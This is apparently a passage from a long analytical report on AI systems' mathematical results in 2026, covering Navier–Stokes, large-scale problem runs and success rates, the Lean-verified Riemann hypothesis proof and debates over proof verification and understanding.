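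The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, at Anthropic, took up this programme in their own time. They worked on it for almost a year with Claude and Codex, according to Willison, and made their main advance in mid-August. They proved that solutions can break down under a fully smooth force for the porous rock equation, the Euler equations, and the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose density varies slightly.

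Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that extending these results to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future. A few days earlier, on September 3, he had called a mainly AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic" (Tao, 2026). Experts therefore no longer regarded the problem as out of reach when the agents solved it.

The agents did more than complete the last step of the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method. In that method, as Tao (2026) summarises it, the coarse flow amplifies the fine waves, but the waves hardly affect the coarse flow. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses its fine ripples to change the coarse flow, by supplying the momentum that the ring around the core lacks. This part of the proof more closely resembles an older technique that other mathematicians had used to build irregular solutions of the Euler equations.

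The link to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer in OpenAI's Euler proof, which, like their work, uses each layer of waves to amplify a finer one. The Euler paper cites them repeatedly and mentions this similarity. The Navier–Stokes paper does not cite them, even though the agents who found that proof had the Euler proof in their prompts. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. They deserve a large share of the credit for showing that a smooth fluid could be made to break down at all, and a smaller share for the particular vortex OpenAI's agents constructed.

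### The model, the number of agents and the human choices

OpenAI calls its new model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company has not published a run with an older model, with fewer agents or without the shared insights, so outsiders cannot measure how much the new model, the number of agents and the shared insights each contributed.

The Euler result is the best evidence that the model mattered. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem in two days, using a modest amount of computation compared with the later run. Alpöge and Buckmaster, both experts, had needed months with publicly available models to solve the version that allows a force. The comparison is imperfect because they also spent time on other equations and the two proofs establish different results. Still, it suggests that the new model needed less expert direction than earlier ones.

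The evidence that the number of agents mattered is weaker. A group of 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI doesn't report whether a group of 1,000 would have found it a few days later. Much of the extra computation may have gone to agents separately trying the same approaches.

People chose the problems, including an easier one whose solution turned out to help with Navier–Stokes. They noticed its importance, reassigned the agents and arranged for groups to share their findings. From what OpenAI has described, none of these decisions supplied a step of the proof or required much knowledge of fluid mechanics. They were like a research manager's decision to give more staff to a team that is succeeding. Without these decisions, though, the agents would have stayed divided among all the problems, and those working on Navier–Stokes would not have started from the Euler proof.

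### How independent was the result?

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results late on September 7, and OpenAI announced its own the next morning. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the pair's unpublished work, much of which they had done with OpenAI's tools. This matters here because a system given hints from an unpublished proof would have done less of the work itself.

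The agents could have benefited in three ways. One was the rumour, which certainly prompted the run. OpenAI says it heard only that two Millennium problems had been solved, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved Navier–Stokes. On that account, the rumour influenced the company's spending but gave the agents no mathematical help. Willison suggests that merely knowing a solution exists might now persuade a company to spend millions of dollars looking for it.

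Someone could also have told the agents which direction to take. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to equations with an outside force after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI replies that it gave the agents all four official statements of the problem, two of which allow a force. If so, the agents could have found this route without being told, although OpenAI's account doesn't show how the company divided its computing power between the statements over time.

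The pair's drafts could have entered the model's training data. The dates don't rule this out, because the pair had a Lean-verified Euler proof by August 22, six days before OpenAI began training the new model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication and that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

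The mathematics provides better evidence. OpenAI's Euler proof needs no outside force, unlike the pair's, and the Navier–Stokes vortex works differently from the layered method the pair built on. Once OpenAI could see the pair's papers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the approaches appeared different. The agents therefore probably did not copy the pair's argument. It would be much harder to detect whether they had absorbed a general idea in training, such as the value of looking for a breakdown with a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair was first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

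### The breakdown without a force, November 20

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. This disproves statement A, which OpenAI's result had left open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the stronger solution. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real problem.

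Without a force to absorb leftover error, the flow must satisfy the equations exactly. Lei and Ren explain in their September exposition, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), that earlier theorems severely restrict one natural candidate, a flow that keeps the same shape as it shrinks. Alpöge and Buckmaster instead used a discretely self-similar flow. Its shape changes continuously but returns, at a higher speed, each time the flow shrinks by a fixed factor.

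Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first computed an approximate flow of this kind numerically, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Computers normally round numbers, and the rounding errors would invalidate a proof. The usual remedy is interval arithmetic, which Buckmaster had described in a July talk (abstract posted online by theHigherGeometer, 2026). The computer replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value and carries these ranges through the calculation. If the final range is narrow enough, the approximate flow must have an exact one nearby.

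The paper is 79 pages long, and the pair also released a Lean version. They had not yet published the central numerical calculation when Faisal wrote about the result the next day.

Tao calls this one of the expected routes to the result. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computers to find a likely breakdown of the Euler equations in a cylinder, and similar methods later became the main approach in the field. Alpöge and Buckmaster relied heavily on AI, but they also knew which route specialists thought most promising. In September OpenAI had used thousands of agents to explore several routes at once, and it has reported little direction from specialists.

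On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The pair and Matei Coiculescu also released a third result, a proof that the Euler equations can break down without a force. OpenAI's agents had already proved this in September, but the new proof was written for people to read. Tao considered it the best digested of the day's three results. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable in a technical sense and its strategy was clear, but Tao thought turning it into a properly written proof would take more work.

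## Large runs over open problems: how many get solved

OpenAI announced the unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs because its systems had found them, so we can't learn much from either announcement about how often such systems fail. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reduces most of the public argument about AI and mathematics to the vague claim that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research tasks with some rate of success. To put numbers to that claim, we need to know how many problems the systems tried as well as how many they solved.

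### First Proof: research problems with hidden answers

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), published on February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. The questions were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones, of the kind a professor might give to a talented graduate student.

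In the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten First Proof problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems for a week with some feedback from human experts. OpenAI first thought six of the model's proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one, and its report *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) puts the number at five or more. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto estimates that all the models together solved "maybe eight" of the problems and also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

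Scores of two, five and eight are all defensible for the February round, because nobody could enforce the rules against human help and nobody formally graded the answers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the June round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran every system themselves on ten new problems, giving each 24 hours and no further human input. Thirty experts then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote them.

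One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, run on its own. The other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that repeatedly calls public models to draft and check an argument. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. All four failed on a problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of it relied on a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, and cited an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

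The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof from a recent paper by the person who contributed the problem, and some copied the paper's labels without citing it. But on a problem about equations with random terms, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

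Harnesses sometimes did better than the models they used, but at a high price. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while a UCLA harness that used the same model cost $4,799. On a probability problem, a harness called ProofCouncil passed at a cost of $712. ChatGPT's $16 attempt failed because its proof relied on two lemmas that did not appear in the works it cited.

Seven out of ten is not a typical rate for research problems, because the organisers' selection made the test harder in one respect and easier in another. They had tried the problems on several public models beforehand, for up to 30 minutes each, and none of those models could solve any of the final ten, which made the test harder than a random set of lemmas. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, which is not guaranteed for an open problem.

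### Ten results in August and an unknown number of failures

In August OpenAI reported solutions to ten open problems by an early version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, none had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. The results included

- new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and on the size of error-correcting codes
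- the first proof that non-sofic groups exist (a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as we like)
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about which groups an associated algebraic object can identify
- a proof that even approximate answers to the closest vector problem, a question about lattices related to post-quantum cryptography, are hard to compute
- answers to three Erdős problems in combinatorics.

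The other results concerned arithmetic circuits, quantum games and the volume of convex shapes. The model also wrote Lean proofs of its arguments.

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI described it as the total for "these problems", or about $200 each. Neither figure includes failed attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems, but had not spent much on each. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If that is right, the success rate was 2%, and if each attempt cost about $200, each solution cost about $10,000.

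Critics also asked whether older models could have solved the same problems. Within a day, Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten with Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group.

Alpöge tried Fable only on problems that another AI system had just solved, so its five out of ten is not comparable with the rumoured 2%. The result does show that a model already in use could settle famous questions before anyone had asked it to, so part of OpenAI's success came from trying many problems. The choice of model also mattered for at least some problems. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on the problem about quantum games and proved a weaker theorem in 2016. A month before the announcement, he gave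 the full problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Astra solved it with a proof that builds on Yuen's paper.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and this time it disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave about 4,000 problems to the same unreleased model that found the Navier–Stokes proof. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

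The 372 results cover about 9% of the 4,000 problems tried, but not all of them are full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% are special cases. That is about 234 problems solved outright, or 6% of those tried. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof, but by October most of the new results were proofs of general statements.

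Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

The release covers most broad areas of mathematics, including number theory, geometry, algebra, topology, mathematical physics and computer science. One paper settles whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Another presents an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, faster than the standard method on very large inputs, though the speedup is far too small to be useful in practice.

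The model solved prominent problems as well as obscure ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions among 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, the success rate was 18%, twice the overall rate. But the company may have left some out or worked harder on the famous ones, so this is weak evidence that importance made no difference. Two of the most prominent results, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, did not come from the standard procedure.

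### Errors and opinions

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 other papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

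None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, whereas about 45% of the 722 did, by Xena's count. OpenAI said it had formalised the main result of 300 (42%) of the remaining 719 papers, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Errors are more likely in the rest, and they can spread because the papers build on one another. For example, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new papers in the release. Still, three withdrawals would hardly change the 9%. Even if a fifth of the 372 results failed, the rate would be over 7%.

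Most mathematicians who commented were impressed. More than three dozen spoke to The Verge and used words such as "overwhelming" and "unprecedented". Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, found that the results included solutions to several problems about percolation (how connected paths form in random networks) that he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to do all sorts of things with them.

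In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that the failure rate was unknown. The figure of 4,000 largely resolves this objection, though it doesn't show how the failures were distributed by field or difficulty. Marcus's complaint about the method is stronger, because OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model or whether the model had used Lean during its search. A week earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

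### Yang–Mills theory and exotic spheres

Two later results from OpenAI were more famous than almost anything in the October release. On October 26 the company published a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent object.

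Proving that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof of this half in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues criticised the proof for not properly crediting the human work it builds on, a fault that the First Proof referees had also found repeatedly. The other half, the mass gap, requires a proof that every particle in the theory has at least some fixed positive mass. It was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

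On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space that can be stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, from the news site GeekRadar, reports that the main result has a Lean proof.

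Neither result adds to our knowledge of the success rate, but the Yang–Mills proof shows how quickly a list of failures can go out of date. In August, Brown said that OpenAI's model could not solve any Millennium problem. In September, the company's agents solved Navier–Stokes but not Yang–Mills, which they had also worked on. A proof of half of Yang–Mills followed seven weeks later.

### A random sample of new conjectures

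OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew 200 conjectures at random from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, each from a different paper. They asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute each one without mathematical hints. If a model failed, a stronger one received its attempt and tried again.

| Attempt | Model | Conjectures tried | Answers proposed | Median cost per attempt |
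|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (63%), with 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Fresh copies of the models accepted 84% of these answers as correct, or about 53% of all the conjectures. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to check the answers.

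Many of these answers were also not very interesting. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review were standard ones that any specialist would try early. Some exploited careless wording. One model used a graph with a single point to refute a conjecture about graphs, although the conjecture was probably meant to exclude that case. Such an answer can be correct, and Lean would accept it, but the conjecture's author could repair the statement in a line. Third-round counterexamples typically took more ingenuity.

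### Is 9% close to a ceiling?

The success rates in these runs range from under 1% to 70%, and much of the variation comes from the choice of problems. The table includes the two runs that Google DeepMind did on Erdős problems earlier in the year.

| Run in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
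| First Proof, June | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | 70% |
| OpenAI, August | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 | about 105 that passed a model's review | 53% |

The runs in the table don't establish a trend, because almost everything changed between them. The October problems were mostly well known, so people had already solved the easy ones and taken them off the list, but few people had worked on the conjectures in the random sample. A list that outsiders fix in advance would allow fairer comparisons over time. Epoch AI has built one from conjectures stated in Lean, and a model must prove each conjecture or its negation.

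The October rate also depends on how much OpenAI spent on each problem. If every problem had the same 9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 61% of them, but if the model could solve only a fixed 9% of the problems, extra attempts would add nothing. Only repeated attempts, as in the pass@k measurements of 2025, could show which case is closer to the truth.

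More attempts helped in at least one case. The same model solved Navier–Stokes when OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once. That run cost perhaps $6.5 million, more than the whole October run by the estimate above. So the model could have solved more than 9%, but how much more is harder to guess, because extra computation can also be wasted. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the harness's runs on 33 open problems, reports that the harness often got stuck trying to patch one gap in a proof without getting closer to a solution.

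We have no human solve rate to compare with the 9%. People have, by definition, solved none of the problems on a list of open problems, but hardly anyone had tried some of them. thezvi quotes a pseudonymous insider's joke that the AI had beaten "dan", the only person to work seriously on the problem in the past decade. First Proof has the opposite bias, since people had solved all ten of its problems before the test began. Nobody has run a fair comparison, which would give mathematicians and models the same random set of untried problems and the same budget.

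Each result from the October run cost $1,100 to $11,000, including the cost of failed attempts, which is no more than about a month of a mathematician's time. Few mathematicians could make progress on a well-known open problem every month, and none could do it across most of mathematics. By this rough cost comparison, the system was already superhuman, even though it failed on nine problems out of ten.

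## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

OpenAI's October release included a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Most of the October papers had come from a single prompt, but this proof took Alpöge and Claude weeks of work together.

### What the hypothesis says about the primes

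There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate is only about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on the size of the formula's error for every x.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors to the zeta function,

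ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave grows roughly like x^β, where β is the zero's real part.

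These zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, and zeros to the right cause larger errors. The primes are therefore as regular as they can be if every such zero lies on the line, as Riemann conjectured. If Riemann is right, the formula's error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million.

The Riemann hypothesis had such a reputation that most serious mathematicians would not attempt it, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of the Millennium Prize Problems, along with Navier–Stokes.

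### August: from 41.6% to 67.2% of the zeros

Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2% while trying to prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the problem, and it tried 650 ideas without finding a proof of the hypothesis.

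Sumner told Claude to try again. Over the next day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical tests on known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

Claude combined existing work in a new way. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but he had to assume the hypothesis was true. Other mathematicians later removed that assumption, and Claude used their results together with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Claude put all the zeros into one algebraic expression, where zeros on the critical line contribute a positive part and the others contribute a negative part. It then used two averages to show that the positive part must be large.

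A simpler case shows how two averages can be enough. If 100 numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 150, at least 67 of the numbers must be positive. If fewer were positive, they would have to be larger to reach 100, and their squares would add up to more than 150.

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have found one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw the work as further evidence that AI could do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it, since nobody had asked Claude to work on the proportion of zeros.

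Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and Maynard saw "no pathway" to one from approaches of this kind. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could still lie off it. In the same sense, perfect squares make up 0% of the whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of them.

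### Who supplied which idea

The November proof started from a different method, which Sergei Stepanov had devised for an easier version of the hypothesis where polynomials replace whole numbers. That version limits how many solutions certain equations can have in a finite number system. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If such a polynomial is zero ten times at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

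One can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method does not carry over directly to the original hypothesis.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises how Alpöge divides the credit. Two quite different ideas had come up in a simpler setting, where one of them had already given a very short proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis. Alpöge steered the work towards a similar setting where the two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

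He steered towards a setting that involves automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. Alpöge and Claude considered a chain of these lifts, each having the effect of one more repeated zero. Claude proposed that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should contain about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

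Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a part of number theory that he did not know well. The work took less than six weeks, according to the Chinese news report *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026). He gives OpenAI some credit too, because he had recognised a version of Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in one of its published results.

This is one participant's account, and Alpöge warns that some of its technical details paraphrase an AI-written summary that may be wrong. But it describes a much larger human role than in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, where the researchers mostly allocated agents and shared findings. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

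Alpöge supplied some of the hints, in the sense of Gowers's measure of difficulty, and we can't tell how much searching they saved. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes result that a system can solve a famous problem without an expert, but stronger evidence that a model can carry an argument well beyond what the expert guiding it knows.

The proof also relies heavily on existing theory. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People who expected the hypothesis to require new mathematics may still be partly right, since the chain of lifts could be a substantial new idea. Specialists will have to understand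 the proof before they can judge whether it is.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no paper. He had an AI-written version in ordinary language but considered it unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

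At ten tokens per line, the final code alone would come to 170 million tokens, or $8,500 at the price of GPT-6 Astra. This is a rough lower limit on the total cost, since the search for the proof probably cost far more.

Other mathematicians began checking the code within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled without errors on the first day. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately repeated the main checks and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

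The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They endorsed the following statement:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

This definition was already in mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The endorsement therefore avoids the problem that arose with the Hodge conjecture, whose proposed Lean statement needed thousands of lines of new definitions.

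Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks cover this result, but the joint endorsement does not mention it. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, which the code does not cover.

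Critics found that some definitions in the middle of the code were vacuous, according to the blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These definitions do not affect the theorem, because its final statement uses only mathlib's definitions and Lean checks every step of the proof. They can still mislead someone who reads the code to learn how the argument works.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

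In September the security company Trail of Bits had shown that a proof could pass in Lean and still be worthless. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a few lines of code that appeared to prove Fermat's theorem. Lean had two ways of running a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text, and the code exploited a case where they disagreed. When the piece was at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole string. Lean could then derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

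The flaw affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used. It was not in the kernel, the small program that checks each step. The trick works only if a proof uses a command that makes Lean accept the compiled program's answer, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom. Fermat's false proof therefore depended on four axioms, one of them added by the command. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs cannot have used this flaw.

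A fault in the kernel would be harder to notice. To guard against this, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked an exported copy of the proof with several programs, some written by other people in different programming languages. A false proof would have to pass every check. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent.

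Different checkers can still share a mistake if their programmers misunderstood the same rule. But after these checks, an error in the Riemann proof is far less likely than one in a long paper that a few referees have read.

A Lean check can also support an accompanying paper only if the paper and the code contain the same argument. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. This problem could not arise at first with the Riemann hypothesis, because there was only the code.

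### Does a proof have to explain why?

The code shows that the hypothesis is true without giving people an explanation they can follow. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge's outline did not help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

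In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis.

De Toffoli and Duede describe well what mathematicians hope to get from a proof, but their definition is too strict as a test of whether a question has been answered. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems now hold without that assumption, even if nobody understands why. But a readable proof might supply methods for other problems, and the 17 million lines of code will do so only if someone can extract the ideas from them.

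Tao treats finding a proof and digesting it as separate tasks. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he urged the field to put less value on being first and to work harder on giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expects this to take some time for the Riemann hypothesis, but notes that people can at least ask Alpöge for help. In September he had been more worried, warning that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

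By November 22, in one of the first attempts to understand the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to it in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it. Sernau's team also produced a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. Much of the original length was therefore avoidable, as Alpöge had predicted.

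A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation, and no checker can decide whether an explanation is good. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised expert commentators. The comparison suits a defined problem because a move can win a game before anyone understands it. But experts could study Move 37 on a board of 361 points, and specialists will need much longer to work through even the short Riemann proof.

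### Masullo's proof without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo and described it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft for 12 years, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been checking it for months. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it.

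Masullo's method differs from Alpöge's. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese technology article, explains that Masullo's method builds on a formula by André Weil that equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. Alain Connes derived a related formula in 1998 that handled only finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo tries to extend it to all of them. He measures the functions involved in a deliberately coarse way, so that only zeros inside a narrow strip around the line contribute. If the argument works, no zero can lie off the line, because he can make the strip as narrow as he likes.

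About eight hours after releasing the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve these before mathematicians could accept the proof. 大皖新闻 reports that Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps, so the speed of these discoveries does not show that the AI models found everything Conrad had missed. In the latest account, from November 23, Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision" and said experts could not yet judge whether the method succeeds.

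Until Masullo repairs the draft, Alpöge and Claude have the only accepted proof, which solves a problem that no human had solved alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as active in late November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

If the revised draft holds up, the human benchmark will change, because a mathematician working without AI will have proved the hypothesis for a wider class of functions than Alpöge and Claude did. That proof took 12 years, while theirs took six weeks.

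## Factoring, physics calculations, research experiments and code

Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody understood it, but few tasks outside mathematics have such a strict checker. A wrong answer to a physics problem can look as good as a right one, and two experienced programmers can disagree about whether a change to a program is an improvement. If AI systems succeed mainly because of good checkers, their lead over people should shrink as checking takes more work or becomes less certain. We can look for this pattern across four tasks, from factoring, where one multiplication verifies the answer, to software changes, where checking depends partly on a person's judgment.

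### Two factoring records in 16 days

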